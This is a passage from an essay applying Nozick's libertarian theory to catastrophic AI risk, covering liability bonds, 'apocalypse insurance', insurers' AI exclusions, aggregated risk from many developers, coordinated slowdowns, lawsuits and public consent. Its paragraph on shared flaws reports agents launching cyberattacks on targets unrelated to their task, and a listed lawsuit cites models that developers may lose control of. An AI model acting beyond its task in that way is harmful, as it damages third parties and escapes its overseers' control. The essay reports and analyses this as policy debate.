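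A simpler safeguard is a bond. Before training a model, the developer would deposit money with a third party, who would compensate any victims and later return the rest. This would keep the money available for claims. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company might already have spent its $131 billion if people sued it in a few years. Choosing the date for returning the deposit would be hard, though, because a stolen copy of a model could still do damage years later.

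A bond also can't make a developer pay more than it can raise. If the developer in the worked case deposited its entire $1 trillion, the precaution would still save it only $5 billion. Small companies might not be able to afford a deposit at all. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such requirements can exclude people with few assets from an activity when it would be better to let them take part. A university training a modest model could hardly deposit $100 billion, so the bond would have to vary with the danger, which somebody would have to estimate.

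### Apocalypse insurance

Insurance and bonds can't compensate anyone for extinction, so the LessWrong user So8res proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay everyone in advance. So8res starts with ordinary insurance, where a hundred people who each have a 1% chance of doing ten times more damage than they could pay for can all contribute to a fund that covers the damage. Someone who takes such a risk without joining keeps the gains if things go well and leaves others with the losses if they don't, which So8res calls "theft with extra steps".

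So8res would prefer a world in which traders refused to deal with companies that didn't pay, which would need no state and no violence. But So8res doubts that people can organise this, and so supports a government-enforced shutdown of AI development.

One commenter on the post estimated the price of insurance against an AI apocalypse. He took forecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of one before 2100, valued the world at 20 times its annual output, and spread the expected loss over 77 yearly payments. This came to about $100 billion a year, which the industry might be able to afford. But, as he noted, this figure leaves out the value of people's lives. If we value each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, the same method gives about $4 trillion a year. So even when everyone agrees about the probability, the price depends heavily on what the insurance covers.

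The probability is disputed, which leads to the most serious libertarian objection. Another commenter pointed out that the developer would have to pay before it had hurt anyone, because somebody believes it will. A lawmaker with the power to set the payment could use the same power against many harmless activities. So8res suggests that betting markets could estimate the risk instead. But people who bet on the end of the world could never collect their winnings, so few would make that bet and the market would understate the danger.

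So8res would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth they expect AI to create. The commenter who worked out the price found a loophole in this proposal. A company could announce that it would keep 10% of the universe and give humanity 90%, then settle its bill by changing the split to 9% and 91%. The extra 1% would be worth far more than $100 billion, but nobody would receive anything today and the danger would be the same. Accepting only money the company already has would easily close the loophole, but the price might then stop a project that had a tiny chance of ending the world and a 99% chance of transforming it for the better.

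A third commenter said that he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but that if he already had $50 million he would refuse it at any price. If the developer owes everyone full compensation, one rich person could therefore make a project with large risks unaffordable. This is less of a problem for a one-in-a-million risk, because even billionaires accept risks that small when they cross the road.

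Several people also rightly objected that a payment in advance isn't insurance. An ordinary insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to inspect its customers. But whoever set the price of apocalypse insurance would lose no more than anyone else if they set it too low.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been taking on less AI risk, although these proposals assume they will take on more. In January 2026, new standard forms came into use that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI broadly enough to include any system that learns from data and can produce text, images, audio, video or code. P&C Insurance Executive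 Intelligence reports that the insurer WR Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy, which removes coverage for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) describes a review of state filings that found no such exclusions in mid-2025 and 2,369 in force by the end of July 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes an expert who expects most kinds of policy to have one soon, though insurers were still deciding how broad to make them.

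Some insurers now offer policies that cover AI explicitly, but few businesses have bought them, and the law firm Fenwick says that exclusions are more common. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that many businesses have lost their old cover without noticing. Her company supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in this claim, but the filings suggest that she is right about the exclusions. A builder whose AI system causes a wall to collapse may now be judgment-proof even though he thought he was insured.

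AI developers have little insurance relative to their risks. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.003% of a $10 trillion disaster. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in a copy of that report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity to cover model providers.

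Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to EconoFact. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and the company's insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The case was about copying books, a much more familiar risk than a rogue AI agent.

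Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), it also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Companies list even unlikely dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But developers rarely say so plainly that they might cause harm nobody could pay for.

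Insurers have little data on AI accidents, but Kalinich most fears that many customers will suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and the total won't vary much. Suppose instead that all the customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The insurer will still pay an average of $100 million a year, but it will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in 100. Premiums that would comfortably cover the independent losses would not save it from bankruptcy in that year.

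### Which of these could a libertarian support?

Liability appeals to libertarians because it lets people act without first asking an official for permission. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) defends it against three scholars who think it should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Nozick thought ordinary liability could keep pollution in check when each victim suffers a large loss. But liability alone can't keep the risk of catastrophe in check, because a developer can't pay damages that exceed its assets (the judgment-proof problem).

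A legal cap makes matters worse from Nozick's point of view. If the law limits damages to $200 billion after a $10 trillion disaster, the victims get two cents for each dollar they lost, even if the developer could pay more. Trout is right that insurers need a limit on what they might owe, but an insurance policy can have a limit without the law capping the developer's own liability. A follower of Nozick could require $200 billion of insurance and let the victims pursue the developer for the rest. This might deter investors from the most dangerous projects, but a cap would make the victims subsidise those projects without their consent.

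A follower of Nozick would also reject Trout's rule that only the developer is liable. A hospital that ignored clear warnings and let an AI system give patients the wrong drugs has itself crossed those patients' boundaries. Nozick would be very unlikely to let the law cancel the patients' claims against the hospital to keep someone else's insurance premiums down.

Compulsory insurance creates a different problem, because an insurer can shut down a developer by refusing to cover it. Trout expects AI insurers to combine into a single pool, as nuclear insurers have, and considers the lack of competition an advantage because insurers would not undercut each other's safety rules. To a libertarian, this looks like a private licensing office with a monopoly the law helped create. If the developers owned the insurer together, they could keep new competitors out by calling them unsafe. Letting developers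 use bonds or their own assets instead would weaken the insurer's power, but only the richest developers could do this.

An insurance requirement is still easier to justify than a ban, as long as a developer can meet it by paying a price that reflects the danger. This partly answers Nozick's question. In the worked case, the developer with $1 trillion can expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm it risks, and other people bear the remaining $90 billion of expected harm without having agreed to it. The developer therefore has little reason to complain if it must cover more of that cost. But this defence fails if nobody will sell the insurance at any price, because the requirement then has the same effect as a ban.

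Insurers turn down risks they can't measure as well as risks they know to be high, so their refusal to cover a model doesn't prove that it is too dangerous to build. A new industry may need several years of accidents before anyone can price its risks. A developer could fairly complain if the law stopped it only because insurers refused to cover it. The people it puts at risk have a complaint too, since they bear the unmeasured risk that insurers declined and aren't paid for it.

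## What if each developer's risk is small but the total is large?

An insurer prices each developer's risk separately, but the public bears the combined risk. Nozick points out (p. 73) that many acts can add up to a serious danger even if each is so unlikely to hurt anyone that it causes no alarm. If a different person does each act, no one person is responsible for the total. Stopping one person would hardly reduce the danger, and banning all the acts would be "unnecessarily stringent", since some would be safe to allow.

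### Fifty developers

Suppose 50 developers each train a model that has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If one developer stops, the total falls by only about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose people must tolerate a total risk of up to 1%. Ten developers together would stay just under this limit, so 40 of the 50 would have to stop. But all 50 have an equally good claim to continue.

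If a single company had trained all 50 models, it would be imposing a 4.9% risk, and people would be entitled to stop it. It would be strange if the company could avoid this by splitting into 50 smaller companies.

The puzzle arises only if each developer's risk is small enough to permit on its own. Five developers with a 1% risk each also produce a total of 4.9%, but removing one lowers the total by nearly one percentage point. Even a 0.1% risk is not small if the catastrophe would kill a million people, because the expected number of deaths is 1,000. Since only a few companies train the most capable models, each may be dangerous enough to stop on its own, which is rarely true of a single driver or chimney.

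The calculation also assumes that developers fail independently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Developers that copy one another's methods may copy the same flaw. If all 50 use a method with a 0.1% chance of failing for every developer that uses it, the total risk is only 0.1%, but stopping 49 of them would not reduce it.

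Racing has the opposite effect. Suppose competition makes everyone less careful, so that each developer's risk is 0.3%. Suppose also that if the company setting the pace withdrew, the others would slow down and their risk would fall to 0.2% each.

| Developers | Total risk | Fall in the total if one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with independent risks of 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.1 points |
| 5 with independent risks of 1% | 4.9% | 1.0 points |
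| 50 sharing one flaw, with a 0.1% chance of failure | 0.1% | none |
| 50 racing, with risks of 0.3% | 13.9% | 4.6 points, if the pacesetter leaves |

The pacesetter's departure lowers the total by about fifteen times its own risk. But Nozick probably would not hold the pacesetter responsible for the whole difference. On his view, a company that outcompetes its rivals does them no wrong, and rivals who respond by skipping safety tests do so by choice.

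### Why may nobody choose who continues?

Picking the ten developers who may go on would take a central authority, and as Nozick observed (p. 74), people living without a government have none that is capable of making such decisions or entitled to make them. The dominant protective agency doesn't have the right to make them either, because it has only the rights its clients have handed over to it (p. 89). People can do together what none of them could do alone, but only by combining things that each has a right to do. For example, two people who each own half of a field can sell the whole field, but they can't sell their neighbour's.

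A majority vote doesn't help, because nobody has a right to do something to others on condition that 51% of people agree. Nozick concluded that nobody, alone or in a group, may choose which of the risky acts to allow.

On the same page, however, Nozick says that if many unreliable independents made life dangerous for everyone, the others could band together and prohibit "the totality of such activities". This is hard to reconcile with the limit on group rights. If no single independent violates anyone's rights, no client has a right to stop any of them, so the agency has no such right to inherit from its clients.

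The best reply is that a person who faced all 50 risks alone would already have a right to defend himself against the total risk, and he can transfer that right to an agency. But he has no right to choose which developers should cut back. An agency could then order all 50 to stop until they had brought the total below 1%, leaving them to decide how. Nozick did not propose this, and it would let one stubborn developer keep the other 49 shut down or demand an enormous payment for its agreement.

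### Drawing lots, and refusing to

Nozick thought the independents might settle the matter themselves, perhaps by drawing lots for a limited number of rights to continue. But each of them does best if everyone else joins and he doesn't. Suppose 49 developers draw lots and ten of them win. The remaining developer also continues, with 39 fewer competitors, and the total risk rises to 1.1%. His risk is no greater than any winner's, and he never agreed to the lottery, so Nozick asked on what grounds anyone could single him out. Under the principle of fairness, he would owe the others the same restraint he benefits from, but Nozick rejected that principle.

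Something similar happened in September 2026. Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of AI progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was up to each company to make its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The proposal was also convenient for Amodei's company, Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

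Even supporters of a slowdown give up little on their own. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Anthropic calls the wait a first small step, so it may do more later, but the gap between its 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 is what we would expect from Nozick's reasoning, because a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals have to wait too.

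American law may forbid developers to agree on a slowdown. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object if a company decides to slow down by itself. The same report describes a July statement by senior employees of several leading labs, who acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". So the plaintiffs would allow only unilateral slowdowns, which competition makes least likely. Under Nozick's theory, customers have no right to a better model next year unless a contract promises one, so developers who agree to wait don't wrong them.

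Nozick hoped for an "invisible-hand mechanism" that would keep the total risk low without anybody having to decide, though he admitted nobody had described one. Zuckerberg seems to think the market is such a mechanism. He argued that competition will push companies to make their models safe, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Competition may well do so for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. But each customer bears only a tiny part of the risk of a worldwide catastrophe and so has little reason to pay more for a model that reduces it.

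### Taxes, permits and payments to stop

A tax on risk would let each developer decide whether to continue. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, a developer that adds a 0.1% chance of one would owe $10 billion, and developers that expected to earn less than that would stop. But the tax doesn't guarantee that the total risk would be safe. If all 50 developers expected to earn more than $10 billion, they would all pay and the total risk would still be 4.9%.

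Permits limit the total risk directly. In his note on pollution (p. 81), Nozick calls J. H. Dales's proposal to sell transferable rights to pollute "elegant" but regrets that somebody would have to decide centrally how much pollution is desirable. For AI, an authority could issue ten permits, each covering a 0.1% risk, so a developer with a 0.5% risk would need five. Trading would move the permits to the developers that valued them most. But a model's risk is harder to measure than a chimney's smoke, and a developer could save billions of dollars by persuading the authority that its model's risk was lower than it was.

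A lottery would be cheaper to run and wouldn't favour the richest companies. But it would give the most careless developer the same chance as the most careful, unless the organisers first measured each developer's risk.

People could also pay some developers to stop, a possibility Nozick raises on pages 83 and 84. Stopping 40 of the 50 would cut the risk from 4.9% to 1%, which is worth about $390 billion if a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. The people at risk could therefore offer each of the 40 as much as $9.7 billion. But the total comes to about $47 for each person on Earth, and everyone would prefer that others paid. The offer would also attract people who started dangerous projects only to be paid for stopping. Nozick argues on pages 84 to 86 that someone who plans a nuisance only to be paid for dropping it provides nothing of value. He may charge only for what he gives up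 by stopping, and since he gives up nothing, he is owed no payment.

A follower of Nozick can't let a government impose a tax, a permit scheme or a lottery just because it works. The tax is the easiest of the three to justify by individual rights. If exposing someone to a risk crosses his boundary, each person exposed has a claim to be paid for it. A $10 billion tax would equal the total a developer owed to 8.2 billion people at about $1.20 each, but nobody would go to court to collect that amount.

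### Suing on everyone's behalf

Nozick discussed this difficulty in his pollution note. Ordinary lawsuits work only when each victim loses a lot. If a polluter costs every American 20 cents, nobody will sue, even though the total today would be nearly $70 million. If many polluters each do this, the victims can suffer badly, and it still isn't worth suing any one polluter.

Nozick suggested that any lawyer could sue on behalf of the whole public. The lawyer would have to pay a share to every member of the public who claimed one, but would keep the unclaimed shares and the interest on those claimed late. Other lawyers would see the profits and become agents of the public, charging clients a yearly fee to collect whatever polluters owed them. Nozick did not insist on the details.

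This scheme suits the problem of small contributions, since a lawyer could collect about $400 million for Americans from each of the 50 developers. Each developer would then decide whether its project was still worth the cost, so nobody else would need to choose which ones could continue. However, pollution victims sue after smoke has reached their houses, whereas these lawyers would be suing over a catastrophe that hadn't happened. A court would have to accept that the risk itself is a wrong and then decide how much compensation it warrants.

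In November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, brought a different kind of suit on the public's behalf. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They accuse the companies of unfair business practices under California law and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to the health or comfort of the public at large. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

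The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones
- building AI that matches people at most tasks (artificial general intelligence) or far surpasses them (superintelligence)
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
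- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may lose control of

Nozick would treat hacking a computer differently from developing a superintelligence. Hacking crosses the owner's boundary, and it is usually clear whose system did it, so the owner can object without a theory of how small risks add up. Developing a superintelligence on one's own machines crosses no boundary in itself, so the case against it depends entirely on the danger to others.

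The plaintiffs want an injunction to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They don't ask for damages, so unlike Nozick's lawyers they would collect nothing for the people at risk. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want financial penalties as well as a court order. Asking for a halt makes sense if money could not repair the harm, but a halt is a prohibition, which needs a stronger justification than a bill for $1.20 each. As of November 13, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

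A halt for all five companies would avoid choosing among them, but it would still single them out from everyone else who trains AI models. OpenAI made a similar point about a separate request by Florida, which in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesman said OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". This complaint is fair if each developer is harmless on its own and only the total is dangerous, but weak if OpenAI's own models are too dangerous, because a failure to stop other dangerous developers doesn't entitle OpenAI to continue.

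### Judging risky acts one at a time

Rabinowitz's charge that Nozick judges risky acts in isolation seems fair here. Nozick saw that risks add up, but he treated this as a complication to consider after asking whether one person's act violates another's rights. Once he has answered "no" for each of the 50 developers, he has nobody to hold responsible. Under the public rules that Rabinowitz wanted, a developer that exceeded its share would break a rule, however little difference it made to the total. But somebody must have the authority to make the rules, and if voters decide who that is, Nozick would ask what gave them the right to decide.

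The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson later described a more general problem of "causal dilution", which is how a moral theory that forbids killing should apply to acts that have only a small chance of killing someone. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Like Rabinowitz, he evaluates the whole system. By his test, a developer would have to show that the people it endangers gain from the way the world develops AI, even if its own share of the danger was tiny.

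In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly because he knows he is one of a group who together cause great suffering. This is convincing about the torturers, who should all stop. It is less helpful when ten of 50 developers could safely continue, because it doesn't tell us which 40 are acting wrongly.

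### If someone else would build it anyway

Developers often say that if they stopped, their rivals would build the same thing. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers.

A developer can't excuse violating rights on the grounds that someone else would have done the same. Side constraints limit what each person may do, so a thief can't defend himself by saying that another thief was waiting outside. A developer that violates nobody's rights doesn't need the excuse.

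The excuse causes more trouble for compensation. Suppose a model kills a man, and a rival's model would have killed him the same day. Taken literally, Nozick's definition of full compensation implies that the developer owes him nothing, because he would have died anyway. If the rival's model had killed him first, the rival could have said the same. Nozick came across this problem in a footnote about blackmail on page 85, where he asked whether a victim is better off because of his blackmailer if someone greedier would otherwise have found the secret. He decided that stating the point exactly was "not worth the effort", but it matters for AI because several companies are building very similar systems. The sensible correction is to compare the victim's position with what it would have been if nobody had wronged him.

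A more serious argument is that a careful developer makes everyone safer by taking the place of a reckless one. If one of our 50 developers withdrew and a company with a 0.5% risk replaced it, the total would rise from 4.9% to 5.3%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers build it. He is right, but a careful company makes everyone safer in this way only if it keeps the reckless one out. If both go on building, the careful company has added to the danger and may also have made the other hurry.

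No single government can stop every developer. If 20 of the 50 developers work abroad, stopping the other 30 would still leave a 2% risk, twice the limit. The 30 could complain that they were losing everything because of strangers the government couldn't stop. If each of the 30 is too dangerous on its own, the complaint fails, since people may defend themselves against one attacker even when another is out of reach. But if only the total risk is too high, the complaint is strong, because the government would be choosing who must stop by where they happen to live.

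National borders have no moral importance in Nozick's theory. If a foreign developer is violating people's rights, those people, or an agency acting for them, may defend against it. But using force against a data center in another country could start a war and kill many people who never trained a model and who also have rights.

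## Has the public consented to the risks of AI?

In Nozick's theory, consent makes a boundary crossing permissible, so a developer that had permission from everyone it endangered would wrong nobody, however large the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a man and two of his family members in a taxi when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked very few of the world's eight billion people, perhaps none, whether he may risk their lives.

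Developers might still claim that people have agreed in some other way, by accepting terms of service, by not objecting, by enjoying the benefits or through their elected governments.

### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), anyone who uses ChatGPT agrees to use its answers at their "sole risk". As far as the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to a user to the greater of $100 or what they paid in the previous 12 months, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240.

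Nozick would probably have respected a contract that limits an AI company's liability, since he thought people could permit others to do almost anything to them. A user who loses $5,000 by following a chatbot's bad tax advice has little reason to complain if he knowingly accepted the limit. But the terms don't address the risk of mass death, so someone who accepts them to get help with a spreadsheet has not agreed to that risk.

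A person who accepts the risks of AI can't accept them for other people. A boxer who lets his opponent hit him can't give permission to hit the spectators. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Even if all of them had knowingly accepted every danger, the company would still need permission from most of the other seven billion people.

Consent is harder to establish for children. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from the age of 13 in most countries, but requires a parent's permission until they are 18. Parents may accept some risks on a child's behalf, such as those of a necessary operation. But a mother who lets her son use a chatbot for his homework has not agreed to let the company risk his life, and he would face the same danger if she had refused.

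Nobody can ask people who don't exist yet to consent to the risks of AI. An AI disaster that humanity survived could injure people born decades later, who never had a chance to refuse. However, some philosophers doubt that extinction would wrong future people, because there would be no future people to wrong.

Steinberg (2024) argues in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* that even adults who read the terms carefully cannot give informed consent to some AI systems. These systems change how they work over time, so nobody can know what they are agreeing to at the time they agree. Steinberg calls this "radical ignorance". But people seem able to give valid consent in other situations where they are just as ignorant. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy.

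A patient can agree to an operation without knowing what the surgeon will find, partly because hospitals have rules about what surgeons may do and patients can refuse further treatment. OpenAI's users have a similar protection, since they may stop using the service at any time. Stopping is a good protection against bad tax advice, but not against a worldwide catastrophe, which would kill former users too.

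### Is staying put a kind of consent?

Locke faced a similar problem with governments, because few people expressly agree to obey one. He argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads has tacitly consented to its laws. A developer could similarly argue that people who go on living among AI systems have accepted the risks.

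Nozick mocked the idea of tacit consent in a story about people who sell shares in themselves. Eventually everyone owns one share in everyone else, and they all vote as one corporation on how each person may live. A few young people refuse to join. Some of the corporation's directors reply that they have already consented by growing up under its protection and staying in its territory. Everyone else realises that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on" (p. 287), so the argument gets little support.

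That is more a joke than an argument, but Nozick gives the argument two pages later. The corporation decides that the young people are free to leave, but they have nowhere to go because no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months. The philosopher David Hume made much the same objection to Locke in 1748. He compared people who can't afford to emigrate to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

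Silence is sometimes consent. If a bus driver asks whether anyone minds a detour and nobody speaks up, the passengers have agreed. Simmons (1979) holds in *The Principle of Fair Play* that, without express agreement, people's behaviour counts as consent only when it responds to a clear choice. No AI developer has offered the public a clear choice about catastrophic risk.

People have no clear way to decline the risks of AI. A woman can delete the chatbot from her phone, but her bank and her hospital may go on using AI. If she moves to a hut in the mountains, she will avoid some dangers, such as fraud by someone who has cloned her daughter's voice, but not a virus that a terrorist designed with a model's help. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) says that people who live inside the systems of a few AI firms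 have "no exit and no voice". This overstates the position of ordinary customers, who can switch to another chatbot or stop using chatbots, but they still cannot escape the worst risks.

### Do people who benefit from AI owe something in return?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people could acquire obligations without consenting to them. Under his principle of fairness, which John Rawls later developed, when people restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. A developer might use this principle to argue that everyone who benefits from AI should bear a share of the risk.

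Nozick saw that the principle could justify a coercive government without unanimous consent (p. 90). He replied with the example of a man whose 364 neighbours have found a public address system. Each neighbour spends a day broadcasting records, news and funny stories. The man sometimes opens his window and enjoys the broadcasts. After 138 days it is his turn, but he would rather have a free day than a year of entertainment. Nozick thought the man had no obligation to take his turn.

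One could limit the principle to people whose benefit outweighs the burden of doing their share of the work. Nozick still objected that the man might benefit only slightly while his neighbours valued the broadcasts highly, or that he might be refusing to help because he wanted to persuade them to broadcast something else.

On page 95, Nozick imagined people who throw books into other people's houses and then demand payment. They may not do this, even if the householder has nothing better to spend his money on, and they have even less claim to payment if throwing books is their favourite form of exercise. A search company that puts AI-written answers above its results similarly gives people a benefit they didn't request and serves its own purposes by doing so. If the company can't demand money for this benefit, it can hardly demand that people risk their lives for it.

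Nozick also denied that people may enforce every obligation. If a man promises to help his neighbour only after the neighbour has promised not to force him, the man has an obligation to help, but the neighbour may not force him to (p. 92).

Simmons thought Nozick had overlooked the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent, the man has benefited without accepting anything. In Simmons's contrasting case, Jones angrily refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then takes water from it every night. Jones has never consented to the scheme, but he has accepted its benefits, so Simmons thinks he owes his share of the work. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

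People who use ChatGPT are more like Jones than the kidnapped man, because they choose to use it. But Jones owes his neighbours a contribution to the well, not permission to endanger his life. Users already give OpenAI what it asks for in return, which may be a subscription fee or, unless they opt out, the use of their conversations to improve its models.

Using AI is also poor evidence that someone thinks the benefits are worth the danger. Suppose a man lives beside a paint factory that might explode, and buys its paint because it is cheap. Boycotting the factory would barely reduce his danger, so his purchase doesn't show that he would accept the risk of an explosion in exchange for cheap paint. Likewise, giving up ChatGPT would barely reduce a user's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

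People who benefit from AI without using it, such as a patient whose doctor uses it to read her scans faster, owe even less. Simmons calls benefits "open" if people can't avoid them without considerable inconvenience. He thinks people accept an open benefit only if they know it comes from a cooperative scheme, don't feel that anyone has forced it on them and believe it is worth the burdens that come with it. In one of his examples, Willie enjoys the well-kept gardens in his neighbourhood but would rather live among ugly ones than spend his weekends gardening. Simmons concludes that Willie owes nothing. By the same reasoning, a patient who likes getting her results quickly but would rather wait longer than bear the risks of AI has no obligation to bear them.

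### Benefits that people can't refuse

Some philosophers think that people can have obligations because of benefits they haven't accepted. The University of Toronto's *Arneson handout* (2011) discusses Richard Arneson's version of the principle of fairness, which applies only to goods that providers can't withhold from particular people. This excludes chatbot subscriptions, because a company can cut off anyone who doesn't pay, but it could include wider benefits such as faster scientific progress.

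One objection to this version is that a free rider harms nobody if he leaves just as much for everyone else. The reply is that when some people refuse to pay, the others have to pay more. This reply works for street sweeping but not for catastrophic risk, because if one person could escape the danger from AI, nobody else would be in any more danger.

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, thinks Nozick's examples are convincing only because the benefits in them are trivial. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants organise compulsory military service, but one man would prefer to go about his business. Klosko thinks the man has an obligation to serve even though he never asked for protection. For such an obligation to hold, the benefit must be something everyone needs for an acceptable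 life and clearly worth the burden it places on the community, and the scheme must share benefits and burdens fairly.

A chatbot does not meet the first of these conditions, since people had acceptable lives before chatbots existed. A cure for a common cancer or a defence against an enemy's AI weapons might meet it. But Klosko considers scientists who could produce enormous benefits by experimenting on unwilling people. He doubts that the benefits would justify this, except perhaps if the experiments could stop a plague that would otherwise kill a high percentage of the population. Releasing a model that might kill people who never volunteered is uncomfortably similar to such experiments.

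Klosko's theory is more useful for restraining developers than for defending them. In another of his examples, a farming community faces a drought and limits how much water each household may use. A man who ignores the limits is a free rider, because his neighbours' restraint saves the crops he depends on. If most AI companies slowed down to prevent a catastrophe, a company that carried on at full speed would be taking advantage of them in the same way.

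The company could reply that its rivals abroad would cause the catastrophe anyway. Klosko thinks nobody has to join a defence that is almost certain to fail, such as the defence of the Alamo in 1836, so this would be a good excuse if it were true. Nozick would not require an excuse, because he thought even an improved principle of fairness could not remove the need for a person's agreement to limit his own activities.

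### Trading risks instead of asking permission

On page 76, Nozick discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Each person accepts the danger from other people's driving and in return may drive. Suppose a city has 100,000 drivers, and each exposes each of the others to a one-in-a-billion risk of death every year. Every driver then bears an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000 and imposes the same total risk on the others.

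Fried's pool would be much cheaper to run than a system that paid people for each risk, but Nozick noticed that it is unfair to some people. Children who die in accidents never get to impose similar risks on anyone else, and the fact that other children grow up and learn to drive does not make up for this (p. 77).

Many everyday uses of AI fit Fried's risk pool quite well. Someone whose AI agent might send a wrong invoice or crash a shared server faces similar risks from other people's agents. Some people use agents much more than others, but most users both impose and bear these risks.

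Frontier AI development doesn't fit, because most of the people it endangers impose no similar risk on the developers. In theory, a nurse in Nairobi also gains the right to train a frontier model, but she would need billions of dollars to use it.

The nurse may gain in other ways, for example if AI makes medicines cheaper. But she would then accept a danger in return for a product, instead of exchanging one permission for another. Fried's pool is attractive because people would willingly run its risks for their own purposes. The nurse might accept a 1-in-100,000 chance of death to travel to her sister's wedding, but refuse the same risk for cheaper medicine.

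### What people would say if someone asked them

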